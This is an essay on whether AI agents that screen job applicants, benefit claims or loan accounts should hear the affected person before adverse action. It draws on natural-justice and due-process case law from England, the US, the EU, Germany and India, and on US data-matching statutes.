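# Should AI agents ask for the affected person's side before consequential decisions?

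## The duty to hear the other side, and the decisions AI agents take part in

*Audi alteram partem*, Latin for "hear the other side", is the principle that nobody should decide a matter against a person without giving them a fair chance to answer. English lawyers count it as one half of natural justice, alongside the rule against bias, and now mostly speak of a duty to act fairly. In the United States, procedural due process covers much of the same ground and binds government bodies. In 1723 an English judge, Fortescue J, observed that even God gave Adam a hearing before expelling him and Eve from Eden. Tindal (2025) repeated the story in *R (on the application of Brockie) v Parole Board*, a High Court ruling on a prisoner's request for an oral hearing. Tindal's point was that an omniscient judge had nothing to learn from Adam, so the hearing must have had some purpose besides finding out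 what happened.

AI agents now take part in decisions of the kind this principle covers. An agent is an AI system that gathers information, uses tools and makes or prepares determinations over several steps. A determination is a decision about somebody's job application, benefit, account or similar interest, or a finding that in practice settles such a decision. The operator is the employer, bank, platform or public body that deploys the agent. The affected person is the person the determination is about, who may never deal with the agent. The question is when the agent must ask for that person's side before an adverse action, meaning a refusal, suspension, termination, or finding of debt or fraud that leaves them worse off.

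### Notice, a chance to answer, and an open mind

People need to know the case against them before they can answer it. In the House of Lords case *Doody*, Lord Mustill said they should usually be told the "gist", including which factors may weigh against them, because otherwise they can rarely say anything worthwhile. A general warning does not meet this standard. Michigan, for example, uses an AI tool to check applications to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-aid scheme. State officials say they tell applicants that their information may go through data matching and review, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about past automation failures* (2026). That notice does not tell a household that, say, an employer's record shows $2,400 for March when the household reported $1,900.

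The person must also be able to use the chance to answer. Daniel Brockie, the prisoner in the 2025 case, was invited to make written representations about his release but sent none. His lawyers later explained that he had mental health problems and trouble understanding documents. A Parole Board member replied that the file showed Brockie knew of his right to make representations, a response Tindal called "totally inadequate and unfair". Short deadlines can do similar damage. MiDAS, the software Michigan introduced in 2013 to automate its unemployment cases, treated any data discrepancy, however minor, as fraud and gave claimants ten days to respond. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud cases and found no fraud in 93% of them. The deadline's effect can't be isolated from these figures, but the error rate was very high even though claimants were formally asked to respond.

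A fair hearing also depends on the decision-maker's state of mind. In *Osborn* (2013) the UK Supreme Court told the Parole Board not to favour the official account of events over the prisoner's. Brockie won on a related point, because a second Board member only checked the first member's reasoning when they should have taken a fresh view of whether he needed a hearing. Developers could easily build an agent with the same fault. Suppose a flag (a signal from a data match or model that something may be wrong) prompts the agent to write to a claimant and set a deadline for replying. If the agent treats the flag as correct unless the reply disproves it, the claimant has still not had much of a hearing.

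### Prior hearing, later review and explanation

A prior hearing is any chance to respond, in writing or in person, before an adverse action takes effect. Later review is a chance to contest the decision afterwards. Lord Mustill accepted that fairness may call for one or both, and the courts decide which by looking at the context. The difference matters to the affected person largely because someone who has only later review may bear the loss from a wrong decision until it is corrected. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) points out that people wrongly denied benefits by a state can wait months for money even if they regain eligibility.

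Later review also works only for people who manage to ask for it. Under MiDAS, people could get a human to look at their case only by appealing and appearing before an administrative law judge. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit claimants, told Michigan Advance that even this review was meaningless because the system's determinations could not be explained.

Explaining a decision is different from hearing the affected person's side before making it. British claimants have a right to a written explanation of any benefit decision they can appeal, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. The explanation helps them prepare the appeal, but it adds nothing to the file the official used to decide. An operator could explain every refusal clearly and still refuse the wrong people, because an explanation covers only what the agent did with the facts it had.

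### Two reasons for the rule

The practical reason for hearing people is that they know things the file lacks. MDHHS's *SNAP payment error rate*, a page from Michigan's Department of Health and Human Services, attributes most errors in SNAP cases to causes that include wrongly budgeted income or expenses, gaps in gathering verification, and incomplete or inaccurate case documents. A household can often supply the missing or correct information with a pay stub or a sentence about a job that ended. It can do less when staff misapply policy, which the page also lists as a cause. The decision-maker needs to hear any material fact from the affected person, meaning a fact that would change the determination.

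It is hard to tell in advance who has a case to put. In *Regina v Chief Constable of the Thames Valley Police, Ex parte Cotton* (1990), Bingham LJ observed that until people have had the chance to put their case, it may not be easy to know what they would have said. He expected that denying someone an adequate opportunity to do so would very rarely be fair.

The other reason is that people have a claim to a say in what others do to them, whether or not it improves the result. *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law* (2013), a commentary on *Osborn*, explains that Lord Reed accepted the argument from better decisions but also wrote of respect for the person and of the "sense of injustice" in those who had no part in the process. He cited research on prisoners' anger and despair at procedures they saw as unfair. The commentary also identifies a third argument, based on the rule of law,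 because officials who listen to people with something relevant to say are more likely to act as the law directs. For the design of an agent, this is mostly the same as the argument from better decisions, since both depend on relevant facts reaching the decision-maker.

Both reasons usually favour asking, but only one still does when no answer could change the result. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic have dealt with such cases. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered pupils whose schools had suspended them without a proper hearing. The pupils argued that due process guarantees a "feeling of just treatment", and that courts should presume an injury whenever officials withhold it. The justices rejected that presumption because some people feel no distress over a procedural fault, and where the suspension was justified, the distress may come from the suspension itself.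 Pupils could recover damages for distress if they proved that the lack of a hearing had caused it. Without such proof, a pupil whose suspension turned out to be justified would get nominal damages of at most one dollar.

The Court awarded the dollar because the right to a hearing does not depend on the merits of the person's case. The sum is small because compensation requires proof of loss, not because a hearing is worth little. The English judgment in Brockie's case goes further in one respect. Tindal accepted that fairness can require a hearing purely so that a prisoner can take part, even though he saw no realistic chance that one would lead to Brockie's release. He added that there must be tenable grounds for thinking a hearing necessary for effective participation, and that written representations may be enough if the Board considers and answers them. He quashed the refusal without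 ordering a hearing and left the Board to decide again.

Notice can also give people time to seek an alternative when they can't change the decision, a use that neither reason quite captures. In *Pathan*, a 2020 Supreme Court case that Tindal discusses, the Home Office revoked an employer's licence to sponsor migrant workers and did not tell one of them, Mr Pathan, for three months. By then, nothing he could say would have saved his application to stay. A majority of the justices still found the silence unfair, because prompt notice would have given him time to look for another sponsor.

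For anyone designing an agent, the most useful passage in these cases is probably Lord Reed's objection to deciding whether someone needs a hearing by looking at their prospects on paper. He called this circular, since the person may need the hearing to show what those prospects are. An agent's confidence has the same weakness because it is based on the file, and a file that lacks a material fact can look as complete as one that doesn't. So an agent's 98% confidence in a refusal doesn't show that the person's answer would be pointless. Even where an answer would be pointless, the person still has a claim to a say, though that claim may justify something much lighter than a full hearing.

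### Where the agents are

In applicant screening, an AI agent compares each CV and application form with the job's requirements and produces a ranking or recommendation before a recruiter reads the applications. The recruiter decides whom to interview, and may never open the applications at the bottom. How much of the decision the software makes is disputed in court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which a federal court in California allowed to proceed as a collective action in May 2025, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening tools contributed to his rejection from more than a hundred jobs. Workday, which supplies the software to employers, replies that the employers make the hiring decisions. The fact missing from an application can be ordinary, such as that the applicant spent two years out of work caring for a parent.

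Since about 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used its Advances Model to check for fraud in new requests for early payments of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. The model, trained on past fraudulent claims, gives each claimant a risk score, and staff review those above a threshold. The model only produces scores, but an agent in its place could also pull records, compare them and draft a finding. According to Counsel, the DWP's own analyses found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant is in a couple. Some groups therefore come under suspicion more often than others, and would have to answer it more often.

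Welfare triage sorts out which cases need attention, and most of the problems it finds are errors, not dishonesty. Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with rules-based indicators to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a SNAP case. An eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that early results were 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than nine dollars per case reviewed. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags somebody who did nothing wrong or is in fact eligible. The meaning of a flag is also somewhat unclear. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool targets the cases most likely to contain a payment error, and then that it targets those "most likely for fraud".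 The difference matters because a family that made a mistake in reporting its rent needs a quite different letter from one accused of lying about it.

Officials in both countries stress that people make the final decisions. That matters legally, but it does not mean that anyone has heard the claimant. A specialist who reads only a flag and the file behind it lacks the claimant's account, just as the software did. Gilman worries that reviewers who do not know the limits of these systems will defer to them too much.

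### Asking the user and asking the affected person

Agents often ask questions already, but mostly of their users. When a caseworker tells an agent to check a household's income, the agent may ask whether to include overtime, and the answer is an instruction. If the agent asks the household why the employer's figure is higher, the answer is evidence about what happened, and the household has no authority over the task. If a claimant replies "please close this review", the agent should pass on the request but need not obey it. Discarding the whole reply would be as bad a mistake as treating it as an instruction. Developers have good reason to build agents that ignore instructions in outside documents, but the agent still needs the facts it asked for.

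The parties' interests also differ. The affected person wants the job or the money and may distort the facts to get it. The user and operator have their own interests, which may conflict with finding out that a flag was false. Under the 2025 federal law, most states with SNAP payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs. That rate counts overpayments and underpayments but not eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away. As one of the experts Blake interviewed pointed out, a state could therefore improve its rate while an eligible family goes without grocery money. So asking the caseworker whether to proceed cannot replace asking the family.

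Sometimes the user is also the affected person. Axios reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. If such a tool asks a claimant which of two employers she means, she is a user clarifying an entry. But if it has found a discrepancy that could lead to a denial, she is also the affected person and needs to know her claim is at risk before she answers.

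### Who owes the duty, and before which step

The operator owes the affected person the duty to hear their side. The agent may ask for it directly or tell a human that nobody has heard it yet, but responsibility does not pass to the software or its vendor. British law already tends toward this view. The Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make benefit decisions and, on Counsel's reading, presumes that a human is responsible for them. Public-law duties do not automatically bind a private employer or bank, but the two reasons for hearing people still apply there, since a bank's file can lack a material fact as easily as a ministry's.

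An agent need not consult anyone before it scans a case or raises a flag that only queues the case for closer review. The duty arises before the first step that leaves the person worse off, which often comes before the step the operator calls the decision. A flag that automatically suspends a payment is already an adverse action, as British families found in 2025 when the tax authority stopped their Child Benefit on the basis of travel records. A flag that delays a first food-aid payment has the same effect as a refusal for as long as the delay lasts. In hiring, the step can be harder to see. If recruiters read only the top fifty applications, an agent that ranks someone sixtieth has in practice rejected them, so any question about a two-year gap in their work history has to come before the ranking.

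## When public law requires a hearing before the decision

Courts were deciding which official actions must wait for the affected person's response long before anyone automated those actions. Their rulings mainly bind public bodies such as welfare offices, state schools and tax authorities. A private employer that screens CVs, or a platform that closes accounts, usually has similar duties only if a statute or contract imposes them. The cases are still useful to private operators because in each one the court had to explain why a hearing was or wasn't necessary and how limited it could be.

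### Welfare and disability benefits in the United States

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how officials cut off their welfare. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing counselling for drug addiction, although he said he didn't use drugs. Before payments stopped, a caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility discussed it with them, a supervisor reviewed the case, and the recipient received seven days' notice with reasons and could send a written statement to a more senior official. But recipients could appear in person only after the payments had stopped, at a full hearing, and they got the money back if they won.

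The Supreme Court held that the city had to give welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their aid. Justice Brennan reasoned that people who qualify for welfare live on it, so stopping it during the dispute may deprive an eligible person of the means to live. Losing aid also makes the decision harder to contest, because someone with no money has to spend their time finding some. At the hearing, the city had to let recipients speak to an impartial official, present evidence and question the witnesses against them.

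Brennan also explained why the written statement wasn't enough. Many recipients could not write effectively, and a letter gave them no way to adapt their argument to the points the official seemed to care about. The city also could not rely on the caseworker to pass on their side, since the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them. An agent that assembles the grounds for suspecting a claimant and then summarises her reply for a human official is in much the same position, so the official should at least see the reply itself.

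Justice Black predicted in dissent that the ruling would hurt the people it protected. If removing someone from the rolls became slow and expensive, he argued, officials would investigate new applicants exhaustively before admitting them, and needy people would wait longer. His objection applies to any rule that penalizes the operator for only one kind of mistake.

Six years later the Court declined to extend *Goldberg*. George Eldridge received federal disability benefits. In 1972 the state agency monitoring his condition sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it had provisionally concluded his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge disputed one point about his condition and replied that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. When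 his benefits stopped, he argued that he should have had an in-person hearing first.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) rejected that claim and set out three factors that American judges still use:

- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

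The justices reached their answer mainly by comparing disability benefits with welfare, though lawyers often read the factors as a cost-benefit sum. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the justices assumed that a worker who lost them might have other income or could turn to welfare. Decisions about disability usually rested on medical reports, which the justices thought suited a written procedure, and doctors could supply the evidence that a claimant might struggle to put on paper. Brennan, now in dissent, replied that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and creditors had repossessed their furniture, leaving the parents and children to sleep in one bed.

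In *Mathews*, Eldridge had a prior hearing in the broad sense. Before his payments stopped, he received the agency's provisional reasons, could see its file and could answer in writing. The case therefore gives little support to an operator that offers none of this and listens only after deciding.

The parties also argued about error rates. When claimants appealed after an internal reconsideration, hearing officers reversed 58.6% of the decisions, while the overall reversal rate was 3.3%. The two figures are compatible because only some people appeal, and those with stronger cases are probably more likely to. Justice Powell gave little weight to either figure, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at every stage, so a reversal did not prove that the agency had misjudged the evidence it originally had.

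Powell's point is a fair defence against a charge of carelessness. But when new evidence reverses an agent's decision, the operator has reason to check the original file and ask whether a question would have brought out the missing fact earlier. The 3.3% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it includes every unappealed decision as if it were correct.

### Hearing someone's side of the story

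Two cases from Ohio schools show how limited an adequate hearing can be. A high school in Columbus suspended at least 75 pupils, including Dwight Lopez, after a lunchroom disturbance. Lopez said he had been a bystander. Nobody had asked him about it, and no one from the school testified in the later lawsuit about what he had allegedly done.

In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a school planning to suspend a pupil for up to ten days must tell the pupil what the accusation is. If the pupil denies it, the school must explain its evidence and listen to the pupil's side. This can happen minutes after the incident, and the Court did not require lawyers or witnesses. The Court thought even this would help prevent mistakes, because disciplinarians acting in good faith often rely on what other people tell them. The same concern applies to AI agents, which rely on other people's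 records nearly all the time.

James Loudermill's case looks even more like a modern data match. Loudermill, a security guard for the Cleveland Board of Education, had written on his job application that he had never been convicted of a felony. The board later discovered a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty without asking him to explain. Loudermill said he had believed the conviction was for a misdemeanour, so he may have answered honestly even though the record was accurate and his answer was false.

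In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Court required the employer to notify the employee of the charge, explain its evidence and let him respond before dismissing him. This exchange could be brief because a full hearing would follow. Its purpose was to check whether there were reasonable grounds to believe the charge and to dismiss the employee.

The justices' second reason was that even when everyone agrees on what happened, the employer may have a choice about what to do, and the employee's best chance of influencing that choice comes before the dismissal. A referee later heard Loudermill's case and recommended reinstating him, although the civil service commission upheld the dismissal. An agent that only asks people to confirm or deny a record would have learned from Loudermill that the record was correct, but would not have heard what he had to say about it.

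### England and the finding of dishonesty

English judges imposed the duty on administrators well before the welfare state existed. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), the local board said that Cooper, a builder, had begun a house without giving the seven days' notice required by an Act of Parliament. The Act allowed the board to demolish such buildings and did not mention a hearing. The board demolished the house, and Cooper, who claimed to have sent the notice, sued successfully. Erle CJ pointed out that an owner might have had an explanation, such as a notice that had gone astray, and thought the board itself would have benefited from hearing it. Byles J held that when a statute doesn't mention a hearing, "the justice of the common law will supply the omission of the legislature".

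Modern courts apply the same presumption but adjust the procedure to the decision. *Doody* (1993), the source of the "gist" standard, concerned prisoners serving mandatory life sentences. The Home Secretary received confidential advice from the judges and then set the minimum period each prisoner would serve for punishment. The House of Lords held that, before setting the period, he had to tell prisoners the substance of the judges' advice and let them make their case in writing.

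The English case closest to an AI agent's work is *Balajigari v Home Secretary* (2019). The applicants were skilled migrants seeking permission to settle in the UK. The Home Office found large differences between the earnings they had reported in earlier immigration applications and those they had declared to the tax authority. It concluded that they had deceived one department or the other, and refused their applications on the ground that their conduct made it undesirable to let them stay. The applicants offered explanations such as mistakes by accountants.

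The Court of Appeal accepted that a substantial discrepancy can justify a suspicion of dishonesty and calls for an explanation. If the explanation is missing or unconvincing, officials may be entitled to infer dishonesty. The Home Office went wrong by inferring it directly from the discrepancy. Before refusing an application, it had to tell the applicant clearly that it suspected dishonesty, and invite them to respond to that suspicion and give any other reasons for letting them stay. Officials did not need to interview everyone, because a letter explaining the decision they were inclined to make would often be enough.

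The Home Office also relied on its system of administrative review, which let applicants complain about the refusal afterwards. The judges found this inadequate because applicants generally couldn't introduce new evidence at that stage, and could quickly lose the right to work or rent a home after a refusal. The judges also recognised that a person who has already reached a conclusion may be slow to give it up.

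An agent could make the Home Office's mistake in seconds. If it finds £35,000 on one form and £12,000 on another, it can report the discrepancy with great confidence, but the two figures are little evidence of why someone gave them. An agent that writes "fraud" before anybody has asked the person to explain has skipped the step that the Court of Appeal required.

### When an answer seems unlikely to matter

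In *John v Rees* (1969), a case about a dispute within the Pembrokeshire Labour Party, Megarry J rejected authorities' common defence that a hearing was unnecessary because the result was obvious. Anyone who works in the law, he wrote, has met "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", and conduct that seemed inexplicable until somebody explained it. The case also shows that the duty can apply to private bodies. English courts have long applied natural justice to expulsions from parties, unions and clubs through those bodies' own rules.

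Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. National authorities have a similar duty when they apply EU law. In *Sopropé* (2008), Portuguese officials had given a shoe importer eight days to comment before demanding unpaid customs duties. The Court of Justice confirmed that people must be able to comment on the information an authority plans to use against them, even if the legislation doesn't provide for it. The Court accepted that eight to fifteen days could be enough in principle, but told the national court to check whether the time allowed had been workable for this importer and whether officials had properly considered its comments.

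*Kamino* (2014) concerned the consequences when an authority fails to ask. Dutch customs officials had decided that two firms had declared garden pavilions and party tents under the wrong tariff heading, and they demanded more duty without hearing the firms first. The Court of Justice held that an objection procedure after the demand could make up for this only if the firms could have the demand suspended in the meantime. It also held that a national court should annul the demand only if an earlier hearing could have changed the outcome. The firms did not dispute the new classification and accepted that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. Since 2015, a related rule in English legislation has normally required courts to refuse a remedy when the outcome would very likely have been much the same.

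The apparent conflict between *Kamino* and Megarry is mostly a difference in timing. A court applies the *Kamino* condition after the person has explained what they would have said, so the judges can compare that explanation with the decision. An agent predicting that a question is pointless has no answer to compare, so *Kamino* doesn't give its operator permission to skip the question. The condition determines what a court does about a missed hearing, but doesn't make the missed hearing lawful. It is also fairly easy to meet, because the affected person need only show that the outcome *could* have changed.

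The part of *Kamino* about suspension may be more useful in practice. If an agent has to produce a finding before it can contact the person, the operator can suspend the finding's effect until the person has answered.

### Automated refusals and penalties

In *Case 1*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and contributors from other legal systems compare how these principles work when software makes or prepares the decision. They use the invented case of a restaurant owner who applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. The platform tells her that she is ineligible, gives no reason and doesn't let her correct or resubmit the form. An official later confirms that this was a formal refusal.

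The invented case is based on a real Dutch one. In 2022 an Amsterdam court heard the case of a man whose online form for pandemic support had stopped with a message that his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that a screenshot of the message was not a decision, so he had nothing to challenge. The court disagreed, because the message had refused him the money and given the reason.

Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, reviews the national answers and finds a basic consensus on the right to be heard. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, also counts participation by the people concerned among the safeguards that the systems share. But the answers differ on whether the right applies when someone is refused a benefit they did not already have. Leonardo Parona, answering for the EU, concludes that the platform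 violated the restaurant owner's right to be heard. The German contributors expect their courts to find no violation, because refusing the owner a bonus takes away no existing right. They note that most German legal scholars disagree with those courts.

Other systems make a similar distinction between applicants and people losing something they already have. *Goldberg* protected people already receiving welfare, and the US Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection. Megarry himself made the distinction in *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), where he held that the British Boxing Board of Control could refuse a man a manager's licence without a hearing. He also observed that the refusal cast no slur on the man's character.

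This line matters a great deal for agents because it leaves job applicants and new claimants unprotected. There are some good reasons for it, since a family that loses its income has already signed a lease relying on that income, and a body that must question every unsuccessful applicant may have thousands of conversations about a single vacancy. But if the purpose of asking is to find missing facts, the line is in the wrong place, because an applicant's file is no more likely to be complete than a recipient's and usually contains less. *Balajigari* offers a better boundary for the worst cases. The migrants in that case were also applicants, but the court still required a warning because the Home Office proposed to find them dishonest.

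The comparison of tax decisions in De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* shows how easily the prior hearing is overlooked. It considers a taxpayer whose income and tax payments were the same in 2021 and 2022, but an algorithm demands more tax for 2022 and imposes a fraud penalty. The authority gives no reason except the algorithm's output. Courts in Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and the UK would probably annul the notice for lack of reasons. Courts in Germany and Estonia would instead consider whether the authority could prove its case. Several countries require the taxpayer to go back to the authority before suing, and Dutch scholars value that stage as a way to catch automated errors early.

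All of these remedies begin after the taxpayer has received a penalty notice.

Being asked does not always protect the person much either. In another invented case, discussed by Zußner and contributors from other countries in *Case 6* (2026), a fraud-detection system flags a man who has received unemployment benefit. He must prove that he was unemployed at the time, but he can't. Under German law he would have to repay the benefit, because a claimant bears the consequences when nobody can establish the facts that support the claim. The fraud allegation is a separate matter, which the state has to prove. An agent preparing such a case should keep the two questions separate, because a lost redundancy letter may justify asking for the money back but is very weak evidence that the man lied.

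### Germany's exemption for automated decisions

Section 28(1) of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to let people comment on the relevant facts before issuing a measure that encroaches on their rights. Under section 28(2) no. 4, authorities may skip this step when they issue measures with the help of automatic equipment. The exception dates from 1976. By then, German offices had automated routine mass procedures in finance, social administration and personnel management, using computers that could print notices far more easily than they could process replies.

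Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, describe how the German legislature partly compensated for this in 2017, when it allowed fully automated decisions in general administrative law. Such decisions need a specific legal basis and are allowed only where the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. Broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registrations are among the few examples. A new sentence in section 24(1) also requires authorities using automated equipment to consider facts a person has provided that matter in the individual case and that the automated procedure would not detect. Taxpayers can use a special section of the return to have an official look at it.

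This duty to consider what people say is weaker than a duty to ask them. Suppose a register still shows a claimant in a job that ended in March. She has no reason to mention that the job ended unless she knows the register still lists it. The 2017 sentence helps people who already suspect what the automated system will get wrong, and they are probably not the people who most need help.

There is still a case for the exemption. Where a fee follows from an address and a fixed rate, asking every household first would produce millions of messages and very few corrections. The exemption is also discretionary and applies only where the circumstances of the case don't call for a hearing. An agent that can converse makes asking easier, but someone still has to check the answers, and recipients have to spend time on the questions.

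Even so, the exemption makes little sense for a conversational agent. The old difficulty was that the equipment couldn't take in a person's reply, but an agent can ask a specific question, follow up on the answer and pass the result to an official. It could also address Brennan's complaint about letters by telling claimants which point is in question so that they can respond to it. Section 28(2) no. 3 already lets authorities skip the hearing when they don't intend to depart from the facts a person gave to that person's disadvantage. The exemption for automation therefore matters most when the authority uses somebody else's data or disbelieves the person, which is also when a question is most likely to produce new information.

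The exception's wording is also outdated. An official who lets an agent gather the records and draft the decision is arguably using automatic equipment, so as agents spread, a literal reading would exempt most decisions from the hearing requirement. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German scholars narrowly interpret a parallel exception to the duty to give reasons. They argue that new technology is a reason to revise the waiver of the hearing as well. A better test would be whether the authority is relying on facts that the person has neither supplied nor seen, whatever equipment it uses.

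Letting a person chat with the system is not a hearing if the system has already fixed the result. Bavaria's 2022 digital administration law includes a useful precaution, which requires authorities that use fully automated procedures to also offer non-digital advice and hearings, with contact details that people can find easily.

### A bank's fraud label in India

The Indian Supreme Court has applied the duty to commercial lenders, so its cases are the most instructive for operators outside government. In 2016 the Reserve Bank of India directed banks to identify and report fraudulent loan accounts. Its directions gave third parties such as valuers and accountants a chance to be heard before banks reported them to the industry association, but did not mention a hearing for the borrowers. *State Bank of India & Ors Versus Rajesh Agarwal & Ors* (2023) describes lenders who closed their inquiry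 into a company after a forensic audit, recording no irregularities, and later classified its account as fraud. A director of another company said he first learned that its account had been classified as fraud when investigators searched his home.

The label barred the company and its directors from bank finance for at least five years after they had repaid the money. The judges compared it to blacklisting and to "civil death". They held that before applying the label, banks must give borrowers notice and let them explain the forensic audit's findings and argue against the classification.

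The banks argued that speed was essential, but the directions allowed six months for the process, which left time for a letter and a reply. They also argued that borrowers had already taken part in the audit. The court answered that supplying information to an auditor is different from responding to the auditor's conclusions, particularly if the lender has not told the borrower what it proposes to do with them. On this reasoning, an agent that has exchanged messages with a customer about missing invoices has not given the customer a chance to respond to an allegation of fraud.

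The banks had more success with their concern about warning suspects. The court confirmed that nobody has a right to a hearing before a bank reports a suspected crime to investigators. The borrowers had a right to be heard because the classification carried its own penalties, imposed without a trial.

Several Indian courts then read the 2023 judgment as requiring a meeting in person. The Supreme Court of India's *State Bank of India Versus Amit Iron Private Limited & Ors* (2026) sets out the procedure that the Reserve Bank had meanwhile adopted. Banks must send a detailed notice of the suspect transactions, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and issue a reasoned decision that deals with the reply. The judges found this sufficient without an oral hearing. But according to Mishra's *Supreme Court Clarifies No Personal Hearing Required for Bank Loan Fraud Classification* (2026), they also ruled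 that borrowers must receive the forensic audit report itself, although banks may black out parts that affect other people's rights. Verdictum reports that the banks in the case had to hand over the reports, accept fresh replies and decide again.

*Goldberg* required an oral hearing and *Amit Iron* did not, largely because different kinds of people were affected. A company with accountants and lawyers can answer an audit report in writing, but many of the New York welfare recipients in *Goldberg* could not have responded that way. An operator choosing between a form, a chat and a phone call should therefore first consider who will have to use it.

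The Indian judges read the duty into the Reserve Bank's directions, which have statutory force and apply to commercial banks whether or not the state owns them. They did not impose a general duty on private companies, and a shop that refuses a customer credit under its own policy is in a different legal position. The closer comparison is an operator whose fraud flag goes into a database other companies consult. Companies that have never looked at the original evidence can then refuse someone a loan, a tenancy and a phone contract because of one firm's unanswered suspicion.

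## American rules on data matches, benefit checks and background reports

Since the 1980s, American legislators and regulators have written rules for what an agency or employer must do when a computer check finds unfavorable information about a person. The older rules, for benefits and hiring, generally require the agency or employer to contact the person before acting. New rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California, which apply from 1 January 2027, mostly let the person respond after the decision.

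| Rule | Decisions it covers | When the person can answer the finding | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Matching Act | Federally funded benefits, after a match with federal records | Before | The program's own response period, or 30 days if it has none |
| Medicaid data rule | Medicaid eligibility | Before | None in the rule itself |
| SNAP unclear-information rule | Food aid a household already receives | Before | 10 days |
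| Medicaid work requirement | Medicaid for many working-age adults | Before | 30 days |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Jobs, where the employer buys a report | Before | No fixed number of days |
| Colorado | Jobs, loans, housing, benefits and more | After | None |
| California | Jobs, loans, housing and more | After, though some people can opt out beforehand | None |

### Matching one government file against another

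In the 1980s agencies were comparing their files to find people who had not reported income, and Congress responded with the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. It covers, for example, a state that compares its food-aid rolls with federal records of Social Security payments. If the match suggests that someone is not entitled to a benefit, the agency must independently verify the information, send the person its findings and an explanation of how to contest them, and allow time for a response before it suspends, reduces or finally denies the benefit.

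Where a match concerns money, the Act requires the agency to verify the amount, the period in which the person had it, and whether they had access to it for their own use. Suppose tax data show interest on a $6,000 account in a woman's name, which she opened jointly with her father so that she could pay his bills. The record is accurate, but she doesn't have $6,000 for her own use. An AI agent could confirm the amount and dates from another record, but it would usually have to ask her whether she could use the money herself.

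The original text required "an officer or employee" to do the verifying. Congress reworded the provision in 1990, and it now requires only that the agency do it, which arguably allows the agency to use software.

Claimants get two notices under the Act. When they apply, the agency tells them it may check their information through matching programs. If a match later counts against them, they get the statement of findings. Michigan's general warning to SNAP applicants resembles the first notice and can't replace the second. The Act also has an unusual means of enforcement, which requires a federal agency to stop supplying records if it has reason to believe that the recipient is skipping the verification or the notice.

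An agency can act during the notice period if it determines that waiting may harm public health or safety. The larger gaps come from the Act's definition of a matching program, which excludes a state's comparison of its own wage records with its own unemployment claims if it uses no federal records. The definition also excludes matches that a law enforcement agency runs to gather evidence against a named person after opening an investigation. In 2016 Congress also exempted matches that inspectors general run for audits and investigations. Fraud work is therefore more likely than routine checking to fall outside the Act, although a wrong inference does more damage in fraud work. The benefit program's own notice rules still apply.

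### The states' objections to waiting

The 1988 Act originally set a minimum wait of 30 days, and states disliked it. For *Computer Matching Act* (1991), GAO, Congress's auditor, telephoned officials in all fifty states and the District of Columbia in mid-1990. Twenty-nine of the 51 had adopted the 30-day notice for at least one of the three main welfare programs. Of the 22 that had not, 13 had no immediate plans to. Nearly all of the 22 thought 30 days was too long, and 21 said their existing procedures, generally with a ten-day minimum, protected people well enough.

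Twenty-three states did not independently verify one of the Social Security files they used, mostly on the grounds that the agency supplying the figures also paid the money.

Twenty-six states gave GAO estimates of what the longer notice would cost, ranging from $20,000 to $10.4 million each. GAO judged the figures unreliable because the methods varied and few states could support their numbers. Twenty-two states included benefits they would overpay during the wait, while only eleven included administrative costs, so their main concern was paying people who were about to lose their benefits. Those payments are an added cost only when the match is right, because the state owes the benefits anyway when it is wrong. A state that assumes its matches are right will therefore overestimate the cost of waiting.

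Some of the 14 states that foresaw unequal treatment had a better point. A family would get 30 days' notice if a federal match revealed extra income, but ten if it reported the same income itself. The shorter period makes some sense for people who reported a change, since they already know what the agency knows. But it also applied when an employer or other payer had told the state about the income, and then the family might know nothing about it.

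Congress conceded both points in November 1990. Agencies can now use a program's own response period even if it is shorter than 30 days. A federal agency's Data Integrity Board, the senior officials who oversee its matching, can also waive verification under two conditions. The data must only identify the person and state what another federal program pays them, and the board must be highly confident that the data are accurate.

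The Social Security Administration's staff instructions, *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), still in use in October 2026, show how the waiver works for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. When the Department of Veterans Affairs reports what it pays a recipient, the computer can record the amount, generate a notice and adjust the benefit without anyone investigating. The agency still has to give advance notice. For matches outside the waiver, the agency instructs staff to try to verify the information with the recipient.

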